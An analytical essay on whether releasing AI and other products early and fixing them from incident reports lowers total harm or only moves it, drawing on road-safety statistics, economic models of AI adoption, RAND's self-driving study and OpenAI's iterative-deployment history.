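# Does learning from deployment incidents reduce total harm or only move it elsewhere?

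## What counts as less harm and what counts as moved harm

Companies that make medicines, aircraft, software or cars learn about a new product's dangers partly from tests and partly from what happens to its users. Some failures appear only in use. Many developers, including AI companies, conclude that releasing a product early and fixing it as problems are reported makes it safer sooner than delaying its release would. Whether they are right depends largely on what "safer" means. A product can become much less dangerous for each user and still hurt more people every year, and a fix that prevents one injury can cause another.

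Suppose a company sells an electric scooter with a weak brake cable. In the first year, 10,000 people ride it and 100 are injured. The company studies the accident reports and fits a stronger cable, which cuts the risk from 10 injuries per 1,000 riders to 2. News of the improvement spreads, and in the second year 100,000 people ride the scooter and 200 are injured. The company's engineers can fairly say that they cut the risk per rider by four fifths, but the local hospital treats twice as many injured riders. Neither the engineers nor the hospital's staff know how those 100,000 people would have travelled, or how many would have been injured, if the scooter had never gone on sale.

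An incident is an event in real use in which a system caused harm or could have. A near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not, such as when a cable snaps and the rider rolls to a stop unhurt. Near misses are valuable because people can learn from them without anyone being injured. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, treats how to report them as a separate design question. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, however, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses "incident" only for actual harm and "hazard" for potential harm.

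Exposure is the amount of use during which harm can occur, such as miles, flights, patients or conversations. The harm rate is harm divided by exposure. Total harm is broader than either the rate or the yearly count. It includes all the harm from a course of action, over time and to everyone, compared with what another course would have caused. Displacement is harm prevented in one place that reappears later, among other people, in another product or in a form nobody counts.

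### Rate times exposure

The harm in any year equals the rate times the exposure. If use grows by a fraction g while the rate falls by a fraction f, annual harm is multiplied by (1 + g) × (1 − f), so it falls only if that product is below 1. For the scooter, the product is 10 × 0.2, or 2, so injuries doubled. To keep injuries level while use grew tenfold, the company would have had to cut the rate by 90%. If use had only doubled, a 50% cut would have been enough.

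On American roads, almost identical falls in the death rate have accompanied both a rise and a fall in total deaths. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026), deaths per mile fell by 74% between 1925 and 1972, but driving grew more than tenfold, so yearly deaths rose from 20,771 to 55,600. Between 1972 and 2024, deaths per mile fell by 73%, but driving grew only 2.6-fold, so yearly deaths fell to 39,254. (Since 1976 the count has excluded people who died more than 30 days after a crash, which makes the later fall look slightly larger.) The rate alone therefore doesn't show whether total deaths rose or fell. Multiplying the rate by mileage also works for small changes. According to the National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* (2026), mileage rose 0.8% in the first half of 2026, the death rate fell 3.4% and deaths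 fell about 2%, which matches the other two figures as closely as rounding allows.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same separation for chatbots. The researchers estimated how many conversations about suicide or self-harm Americans had with chatbots, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. The conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The share with these failures fell from roughly 60% to 33%, but their number rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. These figures are rough because the researchers had to extrapolate from OpenAI's published data to the whole industry. They calculate a 59% chance that use rose while the failure rate fell and a 10% chance that both rose, with the remainder too close to call. They label rising use with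 a falling rate "mitigating", but warn that harm can be large and growing even when that label applies.

That warning applies to a finding in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, that AI use is rising substantially faster than recorded incidents. This suggests that incidents are falling relative to use, but the evidence is noisy because the incident index mixes near misses with actual harms. The finding doesn't show whether fewer people are being harmed.

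The rate also depends on the unit of exposure. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that a count of events doesn't measure risk until somebody defines the exposure behind it, and the choice of definition can even reverse a trend. Elvik (2014), in *Towards a general theory of the relationship between exposure and risk*, gives the example of cars passing each other on an undivided road. When traffic grows tenfold, these meetings increase a hundredfold. Crashes between vehicles, in the model Elvik uses, grow with traffic to the power 1.1, or about 12.6-fold. The same crashes therefore give a crash rate that rises by about a quarter per vehicle but falls by 87% per meeting.

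### What a learning curve implies

So far the fall in the rate has been a given. If it comes from experience, more use should itself bring the rate down, and one might hope that growth pays for itself. Engineers often describe such learning with a power law:

rate = r₀ × N^(−b)

Here N is cumulative use since release, r₀ is the rate at the first unit of use, and b measures how quickly experience lowers the rate. Adding up the rate over every unit of use from zero to N (the integral of r₀ × x^(−b)) gives the harm so far:

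cumulative harm = r₀ × N^(1−b) / (1 − b), for b between 0 and 1

Suppose b is 0.3. Doubling cumulative use multiplies the rate by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, a fall of about 19%. It multiplies cumulative harm by 2^(0.7), or about 1.62. The second half of the use therefore does about 62% as much damage as the first half, which is a real improvement but still a lot of new harm.

A value of 0.3 is at the slow end of what engineers see. *Power law (Duane) model*, a page in the engineering handbook of NIST, the American standards agency, gives 0.3 to 0.6 as typical for industrial reliability tests. (In NIST's formula, b stands for one minus the b used here.) At 0.6, doubling use cuts the rate by 34% and raises cumulative harm by 32%. But these values come from test programmes, in which engineers hunt for faults and fix them, and learning from ordinary public use may be slower.

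Cumulative harm can never go down, so a fairer test is whether harm per year does. Under this formula, that depends on how use grows. If use stays level, harm per use keeps falling and yearly harm falls with it. If use doubles every year, cumulative use soon doubles every year as well, and with b at 0.3 yearly harm rises by the same factor of 1.62. With any steady percentage growth in use, yearly harm eventually rises as long as b is below 1. It falls only once growth slows or if the developer finds a way to learn without the extra use.

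Real failure records are less smooth than the formula. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* fits 14 sets of failure data and finds no improvement in 4 of them. Most of the others show a brief run of early failures, typically about six, followed by a constant failure rate. Where that happens, the lessons come early, from only a few failures, and harm then grows in proportion to use.

Human drivers show a similar curve. Elvik cites a study of people aged 26 to 40 in which those who drove about 1,270 km a year had 72.4 accidents per million kilometres and those who drove about 25,500 km had 5.8. The second group drove twenty times as far and had a 92% lower accident rate, but 60% more accidents per person. The study compares different people, so practice may not explain the whole gap. Elvik uses the term "perfect learning" only for the case in which lower risk exactly offsets greater exposure,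 so that the number of accidents stays level. For example, a driver who meets three times as many risky situations, at a third of the risk in each, can expect the same 0.18 accidents a year as before.

Road researchers also speak of "safety in numbers", which *Can a safety-in-numbers effect and a hazard-in-numbers effect co-exist* (2013) defines as accidents rising, but less than in proportion to traffic. Some curves that seem to show this effect may be products of arithmetic. When Elvik drew random numbers for pedestrians, vehicles and accidents, the accident rate per pedestrian fell as pedestrians per vehicle rose, because the number of pedestrians enters into both ratios.

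### Compared with what

People who disagree about whether a technology has become safer are often making different comparisons. An engineer who wants to know whether a repair worked should compare this year's rate of harm with last year's. A hospital planning its staffing needs to compare this year's count with last year's. Neither comparison can settle whether the company should have released the product when it did, which depends on how releasing it then compares with releasing it later or not at all.

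The scooter example shows how much this matters. Suppose the same 100,000 people travel in both years, and a year of bench tests would have exposed the weak cable. In one case, anyone without a scooter rides a moped, at 5 injuries per 1,000 riders. In the other, they walk and never get hurt. Injuries over the two years would then be as follows.

| Course | Others ride mopeds | Others walk |
|---|---|---|
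| Never release | 1,000 | 0 |
| Release at once, repair after a year | 750 | 300 |
| Test for a year, then release to 10,000 riders | 970 | 20 |
| Test for a year, then release to all 100,000 | 700 | 200 |

If people would otherwise ride mopeds, releasing the scooter early causes less harm than never releasing it, even though the scooter was twice as dangerous as a moped in its first year. Waiting causes slightly less harm than early release if everyone switches as soon as the repaired scooter appears, but much more if adoption has to start from 10,000. If people would otherwise walk, early release causes the most harm of the listed options. The scooter's own injury record, 100 and then 200, is the same in both columns. If the bench tests would have missed the cable, waiting would only have delayed the bad first year.

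*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American policy institute RAND, has the right form because it compares courses of action, each measured against a future without self-driving cars. In one pair of scenarios, cars that go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver, save 1.1 million lives by 2070, while cars held back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, save 580,000. The result depends on the assumption that the cars improve by driving more miles. It also helps that they start out safer than the people they replace, so nobody faces a more dangerous first year while the cars improve, as the scooter's riders did. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband co-founded a self-driving company and states that neither he nor the firm influenced the work.

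Mengesha and colleagues likewise say that a full analysis of AI harm has to subtract the harm AI prevents by replacing other causes of harm. Their chatbot estimate does not attempt this, and it cannot show whether the people in those conversations would otherwise have talked to a friend, a helpline or nobody.

### Four ways for harm to move

Counting everyone's harm over the whole period also includes harm that a repair moves elsewhere. Harm can move to a later time, as when the stronger cable holds for two years and then snaps at a higher speed. It can move to other people if the new brakes stop the scooter so sharply that cyclists behind run into it. It can move to other products or causes if a recall sends riders back to their mopeds. It can also move into harms that accident registers don't record, such as sore wrists from a stiff brake lever.

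Other fields have drawn up similar lists. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, criminologists ask whether offenders blocked in one place switch to another time, place, target, method or type of crime. The book *Risk versus Risk* by John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, which Tumney reviewed under the same title, lists four types: offset (the same kind of harm to the same people), transfer (the same harm to others), substitution (a different harm to the same people) and transformation (a different harm to different people). That scheme has no separate category for delayed or unrecorded harm, and both matter a great deal when the evidence consists of incident reports.

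The size of the problem can be put as a ratio:

displaced share = harm added elsewhere / harm prevented at the target

With 100,000 riders in the second year, the old cable would have caused 1,000 injuries and the new one causes 200, so the repair prevents 800. If the sharper brakes injure 200 cyclists, the displaced share is 25% and the repair still prevents a net 600 injuries. At 100%, the repair would only move harm from riders to cyclists. Climate economists call the same ratio carbon leakage, which the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) defines as the rise in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the cut inside them. The report notes that a rate above 100% would mean the action raised total world emissions, but it also cites studies that find this unlikely in practice.

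*Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) cites official American figures on early airbags. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, a displaced share of about 20%. Driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and caused 19 deaths, a displaced share of about 1%.

We can't assume that the displaced share is usually large. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that displacement is the exception in crime prevention, and that where it occurs it tends to be smaller than the gain. Benefits spread to neighbouring places about as often as crime is displaced, and in those cases the displaced share is negative. Wiener, who collects examples of safety rules that backfire, thinks it almost certain that three decades of risk regulation did more good than harm. Rascoff and Revesz object in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* that such analysis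 tends to focus on a rule's harmful side effects and omit the helpful ones, so "harm added elsewhere" should be a net figure.

The harm prevented at the target is also harder to estimate than it looks. The new cable prevents 800 injuries only if all 100,000 people would have ridden the scooter with the old one. If 90,000 of them bought it only because of the repair, then the repair prevented 80 injuries among the original riders and led to 180 among the newcomers, for a displaced share of 225%. But if the newcomers gave up mopeds to ride the scooter, they avoided 450 injuries, and the share is well below zero.

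## The case for releasing AI in steps and what it assumes

AI companies that release their products early rely on an older argument about technology in general. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means working out in advance what could go wrong and preventing it. Resilience means trying things, seeing what goes wrong and getting better at recovering. He thought resilience was usually better, although he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

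Wildavsky had already given the core of his reasoning in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that people learn from mistakes, so forbidding any trial without a guarantee of safety also prevents learning. The first users of a technology suffer from its early faults, which are then fixed for later users. With fewer trials, more faults stay uncorrected. Trying to prevent every conceivable harm, he added, also uses up resources that people will need when something unforeseen happens.

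Wildavsky and Wildavsky write in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation works when people know what the harm will be, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience needs much less foresight but more wealth, knowledge and organisation. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of the 1988 book, reports that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it.

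Short accepted that much vital knowledge comes only from use, but thought Wildavsky had gone too far. Wildavsky reasoned that since society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep arriving, innovations must do more good than harm. Short replied that many supposedly new hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, and that some of the gain in safety came from governments that monitored public health more actively than Wildavsky's policies would seem to allow. He also doubted that companies' short-term interests would lead them to correct their mistakes, and worried that damage to the natural world might become irreversible.

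### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

OpenAI arrived at its version of the argument through GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs by predicting one word after another. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, but at first withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and write spam. It published only a small version, which MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the full size.

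In May, OpenAI switched to what it called staged release. It would publish progressively larger versions of GPT-2, with time after each for people to study the model and for the company to assess the effects. It also shared the largest versions privately with selected research partners. A version about half the full size followed in August, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* warned that misuse of that version, or a partner's finding, could still change the plan to release the largest. The full model came out in November. In a comment to an American government agency, OpenAI (2024) said it had gone ahead with confidence because it had seen no significant misuse. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone could run a downloaded copy of GPT-2 without OpenAI knowing.

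The terms have changed since then. "Staged release" now usually means giving one system to a few users first and then to more, which is closer to what OpenAI did with its research partners. OpenAI now uses "iterative deployment" to mean releasing a series of increasingly capable systems and using experience with each to make the next safer.

By 2023 OpenAI had made releasing AI in steps a general principle. *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) states that no amount of lab testing will predict every way people will use or abuse a model. It describes releasing systems to a steadily broadening group and improving them along the way. For example, ChatGPT users flagged wrong answers, and OpenAI used those flags as a main source of data for making GPT-4 more accurate. OpenAI also spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, and didn't present gradual release as a substitute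 for testing.

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI says it once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, experience with today's weak systems would be of little help. The company now expects a "continuous" path, on which the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. But it calls lessons from earlier models useful, not definitive, for later ones, and says it may have to restrict some future models to trusted users or controlled settings.

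The argument in its strongest form is that some faults appear only when many people use a system in ways its makers never imagined. Waiting only delays their discovery until the system is more powerful and more people depend on it, so it is better to find them early, while the system is weak and has few users. Suppose no bench test would have exposed the scooter's weak cable. If the company starts with 10,000 riders, the fault injures 100 people in the first year, but if it waits and then sells to 100,000 people at once, the fault injures 1,000.

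This is a serious argument, and I can't see a way around its first step, which is that somebody has to be the first to run into faults of that kind. But in the example, the reduction in harm comes entirely from the small number of first riders. A company that waited and then started with 10,000 riders would reduce harm just as much. With AI, early release also means that the first users get a weaker system.

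### Giving society time

OpenAI's second claim is that gradual release helps society adapt, which could be true even if the company's own engineers learned nothing from a release. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (OpenAI, 2023) argues that a gradual transition lets people and institutions see what AI does, adapt the economy and pass laws while the stakes are still fairly low. This learning happens in places like schools, banks and parliaments. For example, a bank whose staff have dealt with clumsy AI-written scams may be readier for convincing ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), makes the same case in *Our principles*, writing that society and technology change together and that this takes time. He adds that iterative deployment is not meant to be the company's only safety strategy.

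The need for time can also be a reason to hold a model back. In February 2019, OpenAI defended withholding GPT-2 partly on the grounds that this would give researchers more time to discuss the implications. A release gives people experience, but it can also bring the next model closer. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz says ChatGPT set off a huge increase in AI use and spending. If he is right, the public got more practice with AI but less time to prepare for what followed.

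Developers can also prepare people without a general release. In its 2024 comment, the company suggests giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to models that could help attackers, so that the operators can strengthen their defences first. Security researchers do something similar when they keep a software flaw secret until its maker has had time to fix it.

### Brundage's objection

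Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was closely involved in the GPT-2 release. In March 2025 he accused the company of misrepresenting that release in its new safety document, which attributed the caution over GPT-2 to the old belief in a sudden jump. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his reply that none of the caution rested on that belief. He said the company had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, which amounted to iterative deployment. He feared that the new account set up a burden of proof under which a company keeps releasing models unless somebody produces overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

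The documents mostly support his account. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI justified the decision by the risk of misuse and didn't mention a sudden jump. In 2024 it described GPT-2 as an experiment in staged release. In the company's defence, it first simply refused to publish the full model and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. The staged plan came three months after that refusal. The company can also reply that the feared misuse never happened. Altman now calls the worry "misplaced", but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment.

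Checking can be worthwhile even when the outcome is harmless. Mowshowitz points out that nobody knew beforehand what the model would do, and that the purpose of going step by step was to find out while OpenAI could still stop. It couldn't recall the copies it had already published, but it could have withheld the next size up. He thinks iterative deployment is good only if developers also use it to work out when to stop.

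### The comparison with drug companies

In *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (The Hill, 2023), the philosopher Moti Mizrahi attacked the idea of releasing AI in steps. He imagined a drug company, XPharma, announcing that it would address its drug's known safety problems through "gradual iterative deployment". He wrote that nobody would take this seriously, because a drug company must make the case that its product is safe and effective before selling it for general use. It gathers that evidence from people who have agreed to take part in a controlled trial.

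Parts of the comparison support OpenAI's case. Mizrahi himself notes that drug companies keep studying a medicine after approval, in larger populations and over longer periods, which would be unnecessary if trials revealed everything. A chatbot also has no single purpose to test it for, and volunteers in a trial are unlikely to behave like criminals looking for new ways to commit fraud. Caution can also harm people. According to the website Contemporary Thinkers, Wildavsky argued that banning a slightly toxic drug with a long record might lead people to replace it with a much less familiar one.

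OpenAI can also point out that it tests its models and sometimes acts on the results. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company had placed its Astra model in the highest category for cyberattack capability, which requires stronger safeguards, because of evaluation results. Later that month, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) gives safety as the reason, and *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (Ayobami, 2026) reports that the decision followed internal testing.

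These replies don't settle who decides and who takes the risk. A drug company has to persuade a regulator, whereas OpenAI chose its own bar and judged whether the model had met it. Volunteers in a drug trial have agreed to the risk, and a comparison group helps researchers tell whether the drug caused an injury. A public release of a chatbot has no such group, and the victim of an AI-written scam may never have used the product. Wildavsky's argument doesn't help much here because, as Short points out, it concerns total benefits and harms and barely addresses who bears them.

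### Seven premises

For experience with a released system to reduce total harm, several things have to go right.

1. People notice the harms and trace them to the system. Someone who follows bad advice from a chatbot may never connect it with what happens next.
2. The organisations concerned correct what they notice, and others learn from it.
3. Repairs last. With AI this includes lasting from one model to the next.
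4. Repairs do not displace the harm.
5. The harm rate falls faster than use grows, or at least total harm is lower than it would be under delay.
6. Nobody could have gained the same knowledge more cheaply without release, for example through tests, trials or research.
7. Failures are recoverable. People notice them, can stop them and are still able to correct the cause.

The weak conclusion, that release provides some useful information, requires only the first premise. A single well-documented incident is enough to establish it, and hardly anyone disputes it. The claim that release provides information that tests could not have provided also requires part of premise 6. The claim that a product becomes safer for each user requires the first three premises. OpenAI made a claim of this kind in 2023, when it said that real-world use helps it to build "increasingly safe AI systems". That claim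 could be true even if the number of people harmed goes up.

The argument from learning needs all seven premises to reach its strong conclusion, that release lowers total harm. The premises don't all have to hold perfectly, but shortfalls multiply. Suppose a developer notices 80% of the harm and corrects 80% of what it notices, 80% of the corrections last, and a fifth of the harm prevented reappears elsewhere. That removes about 41% of the original harm (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If use grows by more than about 69%, yearly harm ends up higher than at the start, even though each step went fairly well.

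Premise 5 has two versions because the simpler one can mislead. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for disallowed content. If such requests had grown more than about 5.6-fold, GPT-4 would still have answered more of them in total. But a rising total doesn't settle the question either, as the moped comparison showed. The second version, which compares release with delay, is almost the same as the strong conclusion. The other premises give reasons to expect it to be true, but whether it is true depends just as much on how long the delay is and how wide the release is.

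Some of the seven premises are also harder to meet for AI than for scooters. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small, which may not be true of OpenAI's models. A large change would make premise 3 less likely to hold, because old fixes might not work on the new system, and premise 7 less likely to hold, because the first serious failure might also be the worst.

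Unlike the other premises, if premise 7 fails, success elsewhere can't make up for it. The lessons from a thousand small incidents are useless if the next incident leaves nobody able to apply them. OpenAI doesn't assume that this premise will always hold. In its 2023 plan, the company said that the balance of benefits and dangers could shift, and that it would then significantly change its approach to deployment. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

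## Models of when early release lowers total harm

Researchers have modelled parts of the case for early release mathematically, with conflicting results. In one model, it is generally better to release AI quickly so that its harms come to light. In another, it is better to spread AI through the economy over several decades. In a third, it is better to sell self-driving cars as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers. The results differ mainly because the researchers made different assumptions about whether people discover a danger by using a product or simply by waiting, and whether they can undo a release that goes wrong.

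### Learning by use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025) models a planner who must decide whether to release a product without knowing if it is safe or harmful. In each of two periods, the planner picks a scale of use, x, between 0 (nobody) and 1 (everybody). Full use brings a benefit b per period and, if the product is harmful, damage d. The damage is larger than the benefit, so nobody would knowingly keep a harmful product in use. The planner initially puts the probability that the product is harmful at μ, and weights the second period relative to the first by a discount factor δ, which is below 1.

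Gans then assumes that if the product is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the scale of use. The chance is 10% if a tenth of people use the product and 100% if everybody does. If nobody uses it, the planner learns nothing.

Suppose first that the planner can withdraw the product. Releasing it to everybody brings an expected b − μd in the first period. By the second period the planner knows the truth. With probability μ the product is harmful and the planner withdraws it, which yields nothing. With probability 1 − μ it is safe and yields b. Altogether:

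value of full early release = b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

Never releasing the product is worth zero, so release is the better choice when this sum is positive, which happens when:

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

(Gans's 2024 draft prints a minus sign in that denominator, but the plus sign follows from the draft's own payoff.)

If b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, release without learning is worthwhile only when μ is below b/d, or 0.25. With learning, the limit rises to about 0.39. A product with a 30% chance of being harmful is therefore worth releasing only because the planner learns from the release. The planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second.

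A cautious release doesn't help in this version of the model. If a tenth of people try the product and nothing bad turns up, the planner's estimate of the danger falls only from 30% to about 28%. That is still too high to justify a wider release, so the trial has a downside without changing the planner's decision.

Now suppose that whoever takes up the product in the first period is stuck with it. Early users can still reveal the danger, but the discovery only protects people who haven't started. If a share x uses the product first, a harmful product is exposed with probability x, and the discovery spares the remaining 1 − x. The planner's payoff becomes:

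(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b) × x(1 − x)

The first part is what the planner would get by releasing the product to a share x now and to everybody later, whatever happened. The second part is the value of the information. It is zero if nobody goes first, because nobody learns anything, and zero if everybody goes first, because nobody is left to protect. Where a partial release is best, its scale is:

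x = 1/2 + (b − μd) / (2δμ(d − b))

With the same numbers, full release is now best only if μ is below about 0.15. The table gives the best first-period scale for several values of μ, worked out from Gans's payoffs.

| Chance of harm, μ | No learning | Learning by use, can withdraw | Learning by use, cannot withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.26 | 0 | 1 | 0.47 |
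| 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the release can't be undone, the prospect of learning makes a planner who starts at 0.20 slow down and one who starts at 0.26 speed up. The first would otherwise have released the product to everybody, but now withholds it from some people to protect them. The second would otherwise have released nothing, but now accepts some risk to learn more.

In the model, benefits of any kind can offset harm, so early release can be the best choice and still increase total harm. At μ = 0.30, full release brings expected damage of 1.2 but benefits worth 1.63, so it is better than never releasing, which brings no damage. Release lowers total harm if those benefits are prevented injuries, as when scooter riders give up their mopeds, but not if they are hours of office work saved.

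### Learning by waiting

Gans was replying to a model that first appeared in 2023. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) describe an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may also turn out to have many harmful uses, such as spreading disinformation or helping cyberattackers, an outcome they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. For example, they suggest schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that pupils were learning less. They also assume that a more capable technology does more damage.

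Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it has the same chance λ of arriving each year, so every quiet year is some evidence that there won't be one. After t quiet years, an initial belief μ₀ has fallen to:

μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀)

In their example, μ₀ is 20% and λ is 5% a year. The belief falls to about 8% after twenty quiet years and about 3% after forty. The number of users doesn't appear in the formula, so people learn just as quickly if one school uses the technology as if every school does.

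A sector should switch when:

this year's gain > μ × λ × η × (lifetime loss if stuck)

Here η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. If η were zero, the right-hand side would vanish and every sector should switch as soon as the new technology was better. If learning took no time, there would also be no reason to wait. Gradual adoption makes sense in this model because waiting delays some output but provides information, while switching too soon may make the damage permanent. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should switch first, and the more dangerous ones should follow as a disaster comes to seem less likely.

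Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which half the sectors would be stuck with the new technology and annual damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly because its damage grows along with its capabilities. At the economists' discount rate of 4% a year, damage that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year adds up to 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71, over all time. If it grows by 3.8%, it adds up to 500, so being stuck with the technology is seven times as bad. The future benefits grow in the same way, but a planner who waits ten years loses only ten years of them.

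The effect takes time to appear. According to Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, after 20 years about 3% of sectors should have adopted the slower-growing technology and 5% the faster-growing one, because the faster one pulls ahead of the old technology sooner. After 30 years the order reverses, with 29% for the slower and 14% for the faster. The effect also depends on damage being larger than the technology's output. In sectors where damage is smaller than output, they find that faster growth calls for more adoption, though still in steps.

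The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations. One input, the 20% chance of disaster, is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. The assumption that learning doesn't depend on use is a bigger weakness. Acemoglu and Lensman adopted it for simplicity, and defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They leave learning through early adoption to later work.

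Gans calls their assumption "lab learning" because it means discovering the harm in a laboratory before anyone outside has used the product. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the paper, lists harms for which he thinks lab learning is unlikely to work, including misinformation, disruption to education and job losses. He seems right about those. Developers can test in a laboratory whether a chatbot will write a convincing scam email, but they can't easily test how growing up with one affects a generation of pupils. So the right assumption may differ between harms, even for the same chatbot.

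### A product that is safer from the first day

RAND's model of self-driving cars is an easier case, because even the first cars on sale are safer than the average driver. Kalra and Groves compared allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They ran the comparison under 500 sets of assumptions about how fast the cars improve and how fast people buy them. Early release saved more lives in the short term under most sets of assumptions, and in the long term under all of them.

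The size of the gain varied widely. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes the full report, *The Enemy of Good*, as estimating it at more than half a million lives in many cases. Waiting led to hardly any extra deaths if the cars could improve quickly without wide use, but Kalra and Groves thought that implausible. They believed that self-driving software improves mainly through exposure to new roads, weather and traffic, and that small test fleets cover too few miles.

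Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a model that calculates how many people would die each year with and without automated vehicles. They explain that it doesn't predict how fast the cars will improve or spread, so users supply their own guesses. The model can't test whether wide use speeds up improvement, because its results depend on whatever the user assumes.

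Early release would save lives here even without that assumption, though learning by use makes the gain larger. In the pair of scenarios with 1.1 million and 580,000 lives saved, the early cars become nearly perfect in 2035, only five years before the late ones go on sale. But they have a 20-year head start in winning over buyers, and reach 80% of American driving in 2060 instead of 2070. Suppose the engineers learned nothing from wide use, and the early cars stayed 10% safer than human drivers until an update in 2040 made them as safe as the late ones. The early cars would still have prevented some deaths before then, and more people would already own one when the update came.

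Extra travel or public anger could also reverse the result. A car that is 10% safer per mile leads to more deaths if its owner travels more than about 11% further because of it. Kalra warned that a backlash after a single crash could halt the industry, which might lead to more deaths than any other outcome. She concluded that the best threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, and the full report also suggests a middle ground.

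Learning matters much more when a product starts out worse than what it replaces. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a commentary by Kalra, considers allowing cars that are not quite as safe as human drivers. There would be more crashes at first, but the cars might become safer than human drivers sooner and save more lives in the end.

Suppose human drivers in one city cause 100 deaths a year, and self-driving cars replace all of them. The cars start out 20% more dangerous than the human drivers were, and after two years on the road they become 50% safer. If private testing would have taken five years to reach the same point, early release causes 40 extra deaths in the first two years and prevents 150 in the next three. If private testing would also have taken two years, early release causes 40 extra deaths and prevents none.

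### What would decide between the models

Choosing between these models for a particular product requires knowing how many of its harms would show up in tests. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes an interview in which Altman says that the only appropriate way to address AI's risks is "to ship product and learn". Gans's formulas can be used to calculate how good tests would have to be for waiting to be the better choice. In the example with a 30% chance of harm and a product that can be withdrawn, waiting one period to test is as good as full early release if the tests would catch a harmful product about 75% of the time, and better if they would catch it more often.

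A planner who cares mainly about harm should accept much weaker tests. At the break-even point, full early release has expected damage of 1.2, compared with about 0.3 for waiting. The two options are equally good overall because early release delivers the benefits a period sooner.

The number of people who must use a product before a harm shows up matters just as much. In Gans's model, only full release is certain to reveal the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues assume instead that some smaller number of users is enough, and that the first few teach the most. If a trial on 1% of people would reveal everything in Gans's example, its value would be about 0.63, compared with 0.43 for full release, and the expected damage would fall from 1.2 to 0.012. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a recent example of a limited trial.

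The three economists also explain why developers shouldn't choose the size of the trial themselves. Developers bear only part of any harm to other people and, in the model, are more optimistic than everyone else, so they release to too many users. Making them pay for the damage afterwards doesn't fully correct this, because optimistic developers expect to owe little. The economists would have a regulator decide whether a product needs a trial and, once the results are in, whether it can go on general sale.

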